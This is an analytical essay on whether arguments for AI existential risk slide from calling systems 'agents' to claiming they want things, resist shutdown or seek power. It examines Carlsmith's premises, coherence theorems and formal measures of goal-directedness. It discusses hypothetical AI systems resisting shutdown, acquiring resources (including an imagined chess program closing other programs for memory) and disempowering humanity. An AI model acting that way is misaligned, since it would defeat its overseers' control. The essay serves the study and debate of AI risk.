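# From "agent" to "wants" and "resists" in arguments for AI risk

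## What "agent", "goal" and "want" can mean

In computer science, an agent is any system that senses its surroundings and acts on them. In philosophy, the word usually means something that acts intentionally, based on its beliefs and desires. Many arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could endanger humanity start with agents in the computer science sense and end with systems that want things, resist shutdown or seek power. Only some of these arguments justify that step. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, the report of a symposium on philosophy and AI, notes that people increasingly describe machines as agents, including "autonomous" and "conversational" agents.

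Here is a short specimen, made up for illustration:

1. The company's new AI assistant takes in information and acts on its surroundings, so it is an agent.
2. An agent has goals and wants to achieve them.
3. A system that someone has switched off cannot achieve its goals.
4. So the assistant will resist shutdown.

Line 1 is true, but it is equally true of a thermostat. Line 2 seems obvious because the reader is now thinking of people and dogs, so the word "agent" has changed meaning between the two lines. There is another gap before line 4, because to resist shutdown for the sake of a goal, a system must register that shutdown is coming and would interfere with the goal, and it must have some means of preventing it. If a dog that wants its dinner fights an anaesthetic injection, it isn't because the anaesthetic would keep it from eating.

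Published arguments are more careful. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) summarize the worry in one sentence: certain future systems will probably be "agents pursuing goals", and "as a result" they will probably acquire resources, avoid shutdown and resist correction. Taken alone, the sentence resembles the specimen, but the paper then names and discusses the theses meant to support the "as a result". It also states that the argument does not assume that AI will be conscious or have humanlike beliefs and desires.

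### Five senses, from weak to strong

A *perceive-and-act agent* is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook, defines an agent this way, in terms of sensors and actuators. The definition is broad, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a broader sense in which agency is "virtually everywhere", because anything that enters into causal relations acts on something.

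An *optimizer* selects outputs because they score well on some measure. A route planner that compares journeys and returns the quickest is an optimizer. A racing bicycle is not an optimizer, although engineers chose its shape by comparing it with many others. In the *thin sense*, "agent" means only a perceive-and-act agent or an optimizer.

*Behavioural wanting* means reliably steering towards an outcome and finding new routes around obstacles, whatever happens inside the system. A hungry cat wants its food in this sense if it goes round by the window when it finds the kitchen door shut.

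A *represented goal* is an outcome that the system represents and uses in choosing what to do. To say that a system has one is to make a claim about its internal workings, and behaviour alone may not show whether the claim is true. For example, a commuter who turns left at the fountain every morning may be picturing the office, or may just be turning out of habit.

Something has *thick agency* if it acts for its own reasons and has beliefs, desires and intentions. On some accounts, it must also be able to reflect or feel.

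### A thermostat, a chess engine, a language model and a person

| | Thermostat | Chess engine | Language model with tools | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceive-and-act agent | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Optimizer | no | yes | unclear | sometimes |
| Behavioural wanting | barely | within the game | on many tasks | yes |
| Represented goal | only if the dial setting counts | yes, about the board | unclear | yes |
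| Thick agency | no | no, on most accounts | in dispute | yes |

The thermostat follows one fixed rule and compares no alternatives. It does steer in a limited sense, since the heater runs for longer when a window is open in January. But if the wire to the heater is cut, the thermostat keeps closing the same dead circuit, because it has no other way to warm the room. The device compares the dial setting with the current temperature, and the result decides its output, so the setting could loosely be called a represented goal. On a stricter reading it isn't one, because nothing in the device represents warmth as something the heater brings about. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, takes the stricter view. He denies that thermostats plan, and groups them with forest fires and balls rolling downhill.

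A chess engine searches through possible continuations, scores the positions it reaches and plays the move that leads to the best one. If its opponent blocks one attack, it finds another. Carlsmith counts DeepMind's game-playing systems AlphaZero and MuZero as planners, and such systems do seem to represent what they are steering towards. But a chess engine does nothing to stop someone from switching it off, because it considers only chess positions and moves. So a system can have a goal in a fairly strong sense without supporting line 4 of the specimen.

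A language model is harder to classify. It is a neural network that its developers first train to predict the next piece of text. To let it use tools, they run it in a loop in which the model writes a command, a program carries it out, and the result goes back into the model's input. A model in this loop perceives and acts, but it is less clear whether it is also an optimizer. An optimizer produced the model, since training adjusted the network to improve a score, but that doesn't mean the finished model scores options as it writes. Such systems often try a second command when the first fails, and only experiments can show how far this behavior extends.

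Whether the model has a represented goal is harder still to establish. The task appears as a sentence in the model's input, but that doesn't show that the network represents the outcome described and uses that representation. Carlsmith, discussing systems like the 2020 model GPT-3, thought that such a system could be doing something like planning while it generates text, and that its outputs might not reveal whether it was. He also pointed out that a model can write an excellent business plan on request without choosing its words to promote any objective of its own.

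People pass every test, but not all the time. Carlsmith gives the example of jerking a hand away from a hot stove, which looks more like a reflex than an executed plan. People who act by habit or rule of thumb aren't scoring options either, so someone can be a thick agent and a poor optimizer. The later senses are more informative about a system than the earlier ones, but a later sense can apply to a system even if some earlier ones don't.

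### What philosophers require of an agent

Most philosophers would reserve the word for the bottom row of the table. The modern version of that view comes from Donald Davidson's 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes". Davidson held that the reason for an action consists of a "pro attitude", such as a desire, and a belief about how the action serves it. Together they explain the action and cause it. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of someone who wants a soda, believes that putting money in the vending machine will get them one, and puts the money in because of both.

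For an action to be intentional, a belief and a desire have to cause it in the right way, and nobody has managed to say in general what the right way is. Suppose a guest intends to drop a glass as a distraction, and the intention makes him so nervous that he drops it by accident. His belief and desire caused the glass to fall, but he didn't drop it intentionally.

Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that agency takes intentions as well as beliefs and desires. Desiring a soda only inclines a person to get one, while intending to get one settles the matter until there is reason to reconsider. The intention also leads to further intentions, such as bringing a wallet. The review concludes that a machine could model the world and evaluate its possible states and still not be an agent, because it forms no intentions.

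Daniel Dennett's account is based on prediction. To take the *intentional stance* towards an object is to predict what it will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett wrote in 1987 that an object is an intentional system if this works "reliably and voluminously", whatever its internal workings. But the stance has to add something to the prediction. Dung observes in *Understanding Artificial Agency* that ascribing the goal of getting sums right to a pocket calculator doesn't help anyone understand it, whereas "it is after my queen" can help someone playing against a chess program. Dennett's stance therefore makes it legitimate to speak of what a machine wants in the range of situations where doing so has produced good predictions, which may not include someone trying to switch the machine off.

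Machine-learning researchers draw a line of their own. They call systems that learn by reinforcement "agents" and do not usually say this of image classifiers. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that the habit tracks a real difference. His *minimal agent* meets two conditions:

- It produces some of its outputs selectively in response to inputs, as the result of a process that includes learning.
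- That process is sensitive to instrumental value. Information about how outputs affect later inputs influences it, and its function is to promote some form of feedback over whole episodes of interaction.

AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, fails the second condition. During training it labels a picture, receives the correct label and adjusts itself, and the next picture has nothing to do with the answer it gave. In reinforcement learning the system receives only a numerical reward, and what it does helps to determine what it meets next. Butlin's example is DQN, a system that learned to play Atari games. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. After each step it shifts that estimate in the direction of an error term:

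R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward that has just arrived, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the action that looks best there, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose one door in a game gives 1 point and ends the game, while a second door gives nothing but leads to a room where the system can collect 10 points. All the estimates start at zero. After some play, the estimate for collecting the points in the room approaches 10. The next time the system takes the second door, with γ at 0.9, the error is about 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. The estimate for that door therefore climbs well past 1, and the system comes to favour it because it leads to the 10 points.

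By this standard, thermostats are not agents, because they have learned nothing. A planning program that was given its model of the world, rather than learning it, is not an agent either. The standard also excludes a language model that has only learned to predict text, because its outputs in training never affect its inputs. If developers then trained that model by reinforcement over long runs of tool use, it would plausibly count as an agent.

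Butlin's criterion, however, depends on a system's history. He imagines a system that learns from labelled examples to copy what a reinforcement learner does, and he denies that the copy is an agent because it has the wrong history. But if operators try to stop the copy, it is as dangerous as the original, at least where the copying is exact. Butlin's account helps identify which kinds of training tend to produce goal-directed behaviour, but not which property we need to know about to predict how a system will respond to shutdown.

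Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, goes further and suggests that learners which search ahead with a model of their environment may reasonably count as acting for reasons. Dung disagrees. He thinks such a learner only has a represented goal, and that acting for reasons also requires beliefs that are the system's own and probably some ability to reflect on them. In technical writing, *Agency from a causal perspective* also holds that goal-directed agents "do things for reasons", but the passage is about adaptation. Readers familiar with Davidson will take the phrase to mean much more than that.

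Dung proposes replacing the single verdict with a profile along five dimensions. *Goal-directedness* has a minimal form, in which the system keeps seeking certain states across many situations and despite disturbance, and a higher form, in which it represents how valuable outcomes are and which actions bring them about. Psychologists test for the higher form in animals by teaching an animal to work for a food, making the food unattractive, and seeing whether the animal keeps working out of habit. *Autonomy* is the ability to start acting without a prompt and to learn instead of relying on what the designer built in. *Efficacy* is the ability to affect the world without a human go-between. A language model that only returns text has none, and tools presumably give it some. *Planning* is the ability to pursue goals over long periods, and *intentionality* is acting for reasons in the demanding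 sense.

Dung thinks that at least four of these dimensions bear on whether an AI system would seek power. A system without minimal goal-directedness would not accumulate power systematically. If a system acts only on request, or only through people, then people who notice what is happening can stop helping, although Dung adds that it might deceive them or become more independent over time. Disempowering humanity would also probably take long plans. Dung leaves open how intentionality, which philosophers have traditionally treated as the essence of agency, affects the danger, because reflection might make a system less predictable or might make it less dangerous.

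### Whether "agency" names one kind of thing

A profile with five separate scores raises the question of whether "agency" refers to one thing, which people who work on AI safety debated in 2026. Sceptics think the word summarizes other facts, about how a system processes information, models itself and maintains its boundaries. In their view, the summary works well for humans but may mislead for language models. This is similar to Derek Parfit's view that questions about personal identity are really questions about other facts. The sceptics worry especially about treating agency as a *natural kind*, a category that reflects how the world is and not merely what interests us. They think people who do this tend to imagine a perfect agent that maximizes some quantity, and then regard every actual agent as an imperfect version of it.

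Defenders of the concept reply that biology has many useful categories with blurred edges, and that agency is as legitimate as those. They add that evolution and reinforcement learning both favour goal-directed behaviour in things that can sense and move, so the category is hardly arbitrary. They also argue that the perfect maximizer belongs to a theory of rationality, and that one can give up that theory and keep the idea of a goal-directed system. Sceptics have largely accepted this last point, but suspect that many people assume agents will become rational in that sense.

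The dispute matters to the risk argument because knowing that something belongs to a natural kind lets us infer other features it has. Someone who learns that an animal is a mammal, for example, can conclude that it has a four-chambered heart without examining the heart. If agency were a natural kind, finding some of its features in an AI system would be evidence for the others, perhaps including a tendency to protect itself, but each feature needs its own evidence if "agency" is a summary of them. The test cases favour looking for separate evidence, since they repeatedly show some of the features without the others.

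### Equivocation and bridging premises

An argument commits the *fallacy of equivocation* when it uses a word in more than one sense and seems to succeed only because of the switch. No single sense of the word makes all the premises acceptable and also makes the conclusion follow. A reader can check for this by fixing one sense and rereading the argument. If "agent" has its textbook sense throughout the specimen, line 2 is false, because thermostats are agents in that sense and do not want anything. If "agent" means something with behavioural wants, line 2 is true by definition, but line 1 is unsupported, because taking in information and acting on it does not show that the assistant finds its way round obstacles.

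A writer can make the same mistake without repeating a word, for example by starting with a system that "optimizes" something and ending with one that "tries to prevent" something else. The general error is an *inflationary slide*, which means drawing a conclusion that holds only for a stronger sense of "agent" from premises shown only for a weaker sense, with no argument connecting the two.

When an argument supports the move from "agent" to "wants" or "resists", it relies on a *bridging premise*, a claim that would justify the move if it were true. The specimen argument could be repaired by adding the premise that any system that has learned to finish long tasks despite obstacles will treat its own shutdown as another obstacle, and by showing that the assistant has learned to finish such tasks. The added premise may well be false, but the argument would no longer equivocate. A critic could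 not answer it by saying that thermostats are agents too, and would have to dispute its claim about the effects of training.

The best-known bridging premise in this literature is instrumental convergence, the thesis that certain instrumental goals, such as survival and resources, serve almost any final goal and so are likely to be pursued. Bales and colleagues rely on it and note that it presupposes AI systems with goals of some kind. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the step from what would help a system reach its goals to what it will actually do often relies on a further assumption, that the system is well modelled as optimizing goals, which may not be obvious. An argument can therefore state one bridging premise and leave another unstated. A short summary may also omit premises that its author defends elsewhere, so a gap in one paragraph is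 not enough to show that the author's full argument has the same gap.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's argument from power-seeking suits this kind of scrutiny because he sets it out premise by premise and many later writers work from it. The labels below are Thorstad's, and the premises follow Carlsmith's short version, which covers the period up to 2070.

| Label | Premise | Words to watch |
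|---|---|---|
| Possibility | It will become feasible and affordable to build AI systems that are powerful and agentic in the relevant way. | agentic |
| Incentives | There will be strong incentives to build them. | none, but "them" refers to agentic systems |
| Alignment Difficulty | Aligned systems that are powerful and agentic will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. | agentic, misaligned |
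| Power-Seeking | Some of these misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways. | misaligned, seek |
| Disempowerment | The problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost its power. | none, but "the problem" is the seeking of power |
| Catastrophe | That loss of power will be an existential catastrophe. | none |

In the longer version, each premise is conditional on those before it. It replaces "agentic" with three properties (advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness) and "misaligned" with a phrase about problems with a system's objectives, but keeps "seek". Carlsmith put the probability that all the premises are true at about 5 per cent in April 2021 and at more than 10 per cent a year later.

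Carlsmith applies "misaligned" only to unintended behaviour that results from problems with a system's objectives, so a system must have objectives to be misaligned. A thermostat that overheats the house because of a broken sensor is faulty but not misaligned. With "seek", the argument moves from what the systems are like to what they will do. Carlsmith contrasts such systems with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up and contain but is not *trying* to spread. That contrast holds only if the systems have at least behavioural wants.

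He uses a modest notion of agency, modeled on ordinary human planning, such as arranging a trip from New York to San Francisco. A system qualifies if it is close enough to that to justify the same predictions. He names confusion about these abstractions as one of his top candidates for how arguments like his might mislead. He still uses them because he thinks the argument is strongest when it relies on the expectation that something like planning in pursuit of objectives will develop.

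## From pursuing goals to maximizing utility

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, makes the clearest explicit accusation of an inflationary slide. As she reconstructs it, the basic case for existential risk is that superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed, that their goals will probably be terrible for humans, and that the systems will therefore probably take control of the future and ruin it. She objects that the reasons for expecting goal-directed systems may only support expecting a mild kind of goal-directedness, whereas most goals are deadly only in systems with an extreme kind.

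The extreme kind is *utility maximization*. A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, and a utility maximizer always does whatever it believes will lead to the highest number. Such a system has a reason to control anything that affects the outcome, which may be nearly everything. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy them both, but they would compete for energy if either project might fail for lack of it. She allows for exceptions, such as a utility function that is easy to satisfy or that covers only the near future.

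A system can tend towards an outcome without seeking whatever would promote it. Grace gives the example of a robot that runs on a huge list of rules, such as "if in the hallway, move north". A designer could choose the rules so that the robot reliably tidies a house. But even if new shelves would help, the robot won't look for them, because it doesn't compare outcomes and has no rule about shelves. It also has no tendency to turn itself into a more single-minded tidier, unless its rules happen to lead there.

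Grace calls systems that push towards goals without maximizing utility *pseudo-agents*. Every real system is one, because exact maximization takes more computation than anything physical can perform. She describes a range from a thermostat, through one that also controls the windows, to a system that buys research and builds a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees. Humans may not be very far along this range, but Grace thinks they are already enough like maximizers to be alarming. So the risk argument only requires systems that are far enough along, not perfect maximizers. She points out that nobody knows how far is enough, or how strongly anything pushes AI systems in that direction.

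Commercial pressure certainly pushes AI systems some of the way toward maximizing utility, because a system that can work out its own strategy for an objective saves its owner work. In principle a maximizer would do this best, but if maximizers cause disasters whenever their goals are slightly wrong, they should also cause smaller mishaps that buyers will notice. Employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. Grace therefore expects the market to settle on systems that behave like someone trying to make Walmart profitable, who would plan and forecast but would not build nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brains. She also expects more goal-directedness than is good for society, because some of the harm falls on people other than the buyer. Her argument also depends on the mishaps coming early, since buyers would have no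 reason to avoid a system that misbehaves only once it is powerful enough to get away with it.

Chess programs seem to support her. They find moves no human would find, yet they have not closed other programs on the computer to free memory for their search. Defenders of the risk argument have described how one might. Suppose that a learning chess system sometimes searches so widely that the computer runs out of memory, and the operating system responds by closing other programs. The chess system then has more memory, evaluates positions better and wins more often, so training reinforces the wide search. The system never represents the other programs. If this hypothetical story is right, a system can acquire resources while being an agent only in the thin sense. But the system has learned only a single trick, which would stop working if the operating system began closing the chess program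 instead.

Grace guessed in 2022 that machine learning was producing systems closer to the rule-following robot than to a maximizer, but added that the systems of the time were not the concern. Training on long tasks may change the kind of system produced, since Nate Soares has argued that success at such tasks is linked to wanting in the behavioural sense.

### The three-cent loss

Coherence arguments would close Grace's gap in another way. If every sufficiently capable system must come to act like a utility maximizer, this will happen even when companies ask for systems that pursue goals without maximizing utility.

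Since actions have uncertain results, these arguments concern *expected* utility. To find the expected utility of an action, multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability given the action, and add up the results:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

If an action has a 30 per cent chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 70 per cent chance of an outcome worth nothing, its expected utility is 3. An expected utility maximizer always picks the action with the highest expected utility.

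Suppose an agent's preferences don't fit this pattern. It prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and it will pay one cent to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A and a dollar, and meets a trader.

| Swap | The agent gives | The agent gets | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | A | $1.00 |
| 1 | A and one cent | C | $0.99 |
| 2 | C and one cent | B | $0.98 |
| 3 | B and one cent | A | $0.97 |

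After willingly making three swaps, the agent holds what it began with and is three cents poorer. The trader can repeat the cycle until the dollar is gone. This is called a *money pump*. No utility function fits the agent's preferences, because A's number would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

A coherence argument generalizes from such cases. Its first premise is that anyone whose preferences don't fit the maximization of expected utility is liable to give up things of value for nothing. Its second premise is that advanced AI systems will not do that. The conclusion is that these systems will behave as expected utility maximizers, and many writers add that they will therefore seek resources and resist being switched off. If all this held, it would be a powerful bridging premise, because it would apply to any capable system regardless of who built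 it or why.

### A robot that only twitches

In his 2018 essay *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah disputes the last step. He grants that people should model a system much smarter than themselves as an expected utility maximizer. But he argues that this doesn't help them predict what it will do, because any behaviour maximizes some utility function.

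Consider a robot whose motors run off a random number generator, so that it only twitches. Define a utility function over complete histories of the world:

U(h) = 1 if h is the history that contains the robot's actual twitches, and 0 for every other history

Suppose the robot can twitch left or right once a second for three seconds, which gives eight possible sequences. If it goes left, right, left, we can assign that sequence a utility of 1 and the other seven a utility of 0. The robot has then achieved the highest possible score, so it is a perfect utility maximizer. The same method would have worked for any of the other seven sequences.

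Maximizing a utility function doesn't imply self-preservation either. If the robot breaks down after two seconds, the utility function that fits its behavior assigns 1 to breaking down after two seconds. This robot has no use for extra resources. Shah agrees that a superintelligent robot would be a threat if it instead maximized the *amount* of twitching it did, since it might seek resources to twitch more.

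The same argument applies to the agent that lost three cents, which may have wanted exactly that series of trades. This seems like cheating, but Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, found that the obvious remedy, letting utility depend only on the state of the world at a given moment, fails too. He imagines a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. The traveller has spent $150 to end up in the same place if only states count, but may just like round trips if histories count.

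But some ordinary goals concern histories. An author may want somebody to read her book in every one of the next thousand years, and there may be no moment when the state of the world shows whether this has happened. The traveller also never returns to exactly the same state, because by then the traveller is older and remembers the journey. Utility over states is therefore too narrow for the goals people have, while any behaviour at all maximizes some utility function over histories. Ngo concluded that we should stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour and talk instead about goal-directedness, which is at least openly a matter of judgement.

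Shah thinks that people are likely to build goal-directed systems, and he expects most systems that explicitly represent and maximize a utility function to behave in a goal-directed way. But he denies that one can infer a goal from intelligence and the mathematics of consistency alone. In principle, a system might know how to bring about all sorts of outcomes and never act on that knowledge. He adds that if the universe were deterministic and an AI could predict it perfectly, coherence would require little more than that the AI's preferences not be circular. It would be odd if such a weak requirement could show that the AI was going to take over the world.

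### Pressure towards coherence

Ronny Fernandez accepts Shah's argument but thinks it misses a connection between pursuing goals and maximizing utility. Every system maximizes some utility function, but describing it that way is only sometimes useful. The easiest way to predict a chess program is to ask which move would win. This approach doesn't help with the twitching robot, because one must already know the twitches to write down the utility function. Fernandez compares two computer programs that predict the robot. One prints "twitch" over and over. The other models the whole world and picks the action that leads to the specified history, so it is longer but no more accurate. Fernandez proposes that a system is goal-directed when the best way to predict it is to treat it as an expected utility maximizer. He thinks this will be true of most systems more intelligent than we are.

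This is close to Dennett's intentional stance and has a similar weakness, because what is useful to an observer depends partly on what the observer knows. Shah answered that for many people without technical training, the best available model of a laptop is that it is pursuing some goal, yet they needn't worry that their laptops will take over the world. Comparing program lengths avoids most of this difficulty because the result doesn't depend on what the observer knows, although it depends a little on the programming language.

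Grace defended coherence arguments in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), a year before she published her list of counterarguments. Her first objection to Shah is that he asks what coherence logically rules out, when the important question is what it makes more likely. Her second is that a system has to be coherent given the preferences it really has, not just given preferences an observer can think up to fit its behaviour.

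She illustrates this with an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for something worse than the original $5 membership. An observer could explain these choices by supposing that the assistant enjoys talking to the gym's sales program. But if it actually prefers having a membership, better memberships and more money, and weighs these inconsistently from one choice to the next, then it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change.

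Grace also compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy there. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars stay parked for now, but the second couple will probably drive off once they settle the argument.

Pressure to become coherent might come from the system itself, from the people who build or select it, or from competition with more coherent systems. Grace expects a system that becomes more coherent under this pressure to keep roughly the same preferences, with fewer conflicts among them. If it used to value a red ball at anything between ten and fifteen blue ones, it is more likely to settle on twelve than to start preferring one peculiar sequence of trades. It will also waste less effort working against itself, so it will push harder towards whatever it favours. This is a reason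 to expect coherence to make systems more goal-directed in the intuitive sense, even though a coherent system could still behave like the twitching robot.

How strong the pressure is remains unclear. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), with Grace as its main author, gives four conditions that something like the following would have to meet before a system reformed itself:

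- The system can detect the inconsistency.
- The realistic chance of loss is large enough for the system to give the problem priority.
- The prospect of loss moves it to become coherent, and not to conclude, for example, that losing money must be good.
- It is able to alter its own preferences.

Grace points out that humans are still inconsistent in well-known ways after hundreds of thousands of years. A clumsy attempt to fix inconsistent preferences may also fail. Her 2022 essay describes a creature that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes ranks oranges above pears and sometimes below, so it decides to value them equally, but its preferences are still circular.

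Grace and Shah realized in the discussion of her 2021 post that they had been talking about different steps. Her argument concerns the step from having goals weakly to having them strongly. Shah accepted that coherence could exert some pressure there, but said he had meant to challenge the earlier step, from being intelligent to having goals at all. He doubted that the language model GPT-3 could accurately be described as caring about anything, and thought the same might be true of a superintelligent expert system. Grace agreed that the pressure probably doesn't exist for a system with no goals. Another commenter suggested changing "imply" to "entail" in the title of Shah's essay, since people often use "imply" for what is merely likely. The essay now appears with "entail" in its title on the Alignment Forum's *Coherence Arguments* page.

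Ngo was harder to satisfy, and objected that Grace appeals to a system's internal preferences without saying what they are. Her closest attempt at a definition, in a footnote, refers to a tendency to favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances, which is again a fact about behaviour. He compared expected utility to the health points of characters in computer games. One could prove theorems about health points, and real people do die if they suffer enough damage, but it doesn't follow that people have health points.

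A defender replied that a theory of health points would be a triumph if it told doctors how to choose between patients. Ngo agreed about choosing between patients, but he wouldn't want anyone to design an artificial liver by trying to maximize its health points. Similarly, a utility function can summarize a system's familiar choices well but still be a poor guide to how the system works, which we need to know when it faces a new choice, such as whether to allow a shutdown.

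### Whether there are any coherence theorems

Writers on AI safety had long cited theorems as showing that any agent will be liable to harm its own interests unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. Shah and Grace did not challenge the claim that such theorems exist, but the philosopher Elliott Thornley rejects it in *There are no coherence theorems*. He checked the cited theorems and found that none of them establishes this.

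The best known is due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns preferences between *lotteries*, which are gambles with known probabilities. An agent's preferences fit the maximization of expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

- **Completeness**: for any two lotteries, the agent finds at least one of them at least as good as the other.
- **Transitivity**: if the agent finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, it finds X at least as good as Z.
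- **Independence**: if it strictly prefers X to Y, it still does so when both carry the same chance of turning into some third lottery Z.
- **Continuity**: if it strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture is worse.

The theorem does not concern exploitation. Leonard Savage's theorem is of the same kind, except that it also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences. The Dutch book arguments do concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain only an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns strategies that are worse than some alternative, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

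Philosophers have tried to supply the missing link by constructing a money pump for each axiom. These arguments rest on assumptions, and Thornley disputes one that matters for Completeness. An agent can lack a preference between two things without being indifferent between them. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer the egg with the dollar to the album. If it doesn't, she has a *preferential gap*, and her preferences are incomplete.

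The pump for Completeness is meant to exploit the gap. The woman prefers the egg with a dollar (A) to the egg alone (A−), but has no preference between either of them and the album (B). She can have A now, or turn it down and choose between A− and B. She could turn down A because she doesn't prefer it to B, and then take A− because she doesn't prefer B to A−. She would then have the egg without the dollar she could have had with it.

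She can avoid this by never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. Having refused A, she takes the album, which doesn't go against her preferences because she doesn't prefer A− to it. Thornley proves that this policy protects an agent from every money pump for Completeness and never makes it act against its preferences. The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows in advance which trades are coming, and that it can work out what it would do later. Without that knowledge or skill, he says, one could blame a loss on the agent's ignorance rather than its preferences.

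According to Thornley, the most careful money pumps for the other three axioms all assume Completeness, so they fail too. A naive agent that accepts each swap as it comes can still lose three cents, but an agent can avoid such losses without being an expected utility maximizer. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Adam Bales also rejects the argument that advanced AI will avoid exploitation and will therefore act as if it maximized expected utility, though he thinks the way the argument fails shows something useful about how to model such systems.

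These results remove a proof, but they don't rule out the danger. An agent that can't rank the egg against the album may still prefer either to being robbed, and may go to great lengths to prevent the robbery. Preferential gaps also matter for whether a system would let people switch it off, and Thornley has proved separate theorems on that question.

When the dispute resumed in 2026, defenders of coherence arguments said that Shah's objection had never addressed the real argument. In their view, an AI system with circular preferences will do badly in almost any training environment that grades later outcomes, so training will remove those preferences, along with any preference for particular histories of pointless trades. Similarly, animals mostly behave as if they had ranked desires because the wasteful ones left fewer descendants.

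Critics replied that the argument is good, but that its crucial premise is that training makes systems care about outcomes, and that the theorems add little once this is assumed. One critic imagined a classroom stock market in which the pupils don't care about making pretend money and only want prices to match their favourite funny numbers. Nobody would bother to take the many easy profits available. A defender answered that those pupils would soon run out of money, leaving the market to anyone who traded coherently. The answer is fair, but it requires someone in the class to care about the money, or at least trade as if they did.

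### Separating goals from mere descriptions

If every behavior fits some utility function, it would help to have a test for goal-directedness that the twitching robot fails. Shah gives an informal one, which compares two programs that play noughts and crosses perfectly. One searches ahead for the best move, and the other looks up its move in a giant table. They play identically until someone reverses the rules, so that whoever gets three in a row loses. The searching program still plays perfectly, but the other follows its table and loses to any minimally competent opponent.

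*Discovering Agents* (2022), by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, turns a related idea into a formal definition. Roughly, agents are systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. In the paper's causal models, a researcher can look for an agent by altering the effects of a system's actions and checking whether its behaviour changes. If someone changed the twitching robot's surroundings so that every left twitch rang a bell, the robot would twitch as before, so it is not an agent by this definition.

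Whether a language model counts as adapting to a change can depend on whether we include its training process. A trained model may not respond to a change it cannot detect, but it would have turned out differently if its developers had trained it in the altered world. One could then attribute the adaptation to the model and its training process together. To predict whether a deployed system would find a way around an off switch, however, we need to know how the model responds without further training.

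Laurent Orseau, Simon McGill and Shane Legg take Dennett's idea as their starting point in *Agents and Devices* (2018). They compare two explanations of the same behaviour. Described as a *device*, a system is a direct mapping from inputs to outputs. Described as an *agent*, it is something that optimizes a function. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that it is an agent:

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) × P(agent) / P(behaviour)

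Suppose an object in a grid moves to the same square from many starting points, going round any walls in between. Before watching it, an observer considers both explanations equally likely. If the behaviour has a probability of, say, 0.08 under the agent explanation and 0.02 under the device explanation, the observer should be 80 per cent confident that the object is an agent. The robot's twitches don't favour the agent explanation in this way. A utility function that fits them has to include the whole sequence, so it is at least as complicated as a list of the twitches, and an observer who favours simple explanations will give it little weight. Fernandez's comparison of program lengths relies on the same idea. The result also depends on how likely the observer considered each explanation beforehand, which is why the paper's subtitle calls its definition of agency relative.

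*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, replaces the choice between two labels with a matter of degree. A system is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that the hypothesis that it is maximizing that function helps to predict what it does. The hypothesis allows for mistakes, since it gives better options a higher probability without making the best one certain. For a single choice among n options, the measure comes to

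the average of log₂ p(a) + log₂ n

Here p(a) is the probability that the best-fitting version of the hypothesis assigns to the option the system chose, and the average is over the system's actual choices. The second term subtracts the score for blind guessing. With two options, a system scores 1 bit if it always picks the better one, about 0.53 if it does so nine times in ten, and 0 if it picks at random.

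If the researcher may use any utility function, the problem of the twitching robot returns, because a function that rewards exactly its twitches predicts them perfectly and earns the maximum score. To get an informative answer, the researcher has to decide which outcomes the utility function may depend on, such as the position of an object or the number of points in a game. A chess engine will score highly for winning at chess, but that score doesn't measure whether it is goal-directed about staying switched on. To measure that in any system, the researcher has to include staying switched on among the outcomes and give the system some way of affecting it.

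## Wanting defined by behaviour

When critics object that the risk argument moves from "agent" to "wants" without justification, its defenders often reply that they only ever meant "want" in the behavioural sense. If so, a critic can't refute them just by pointing out that machines have no inner life.

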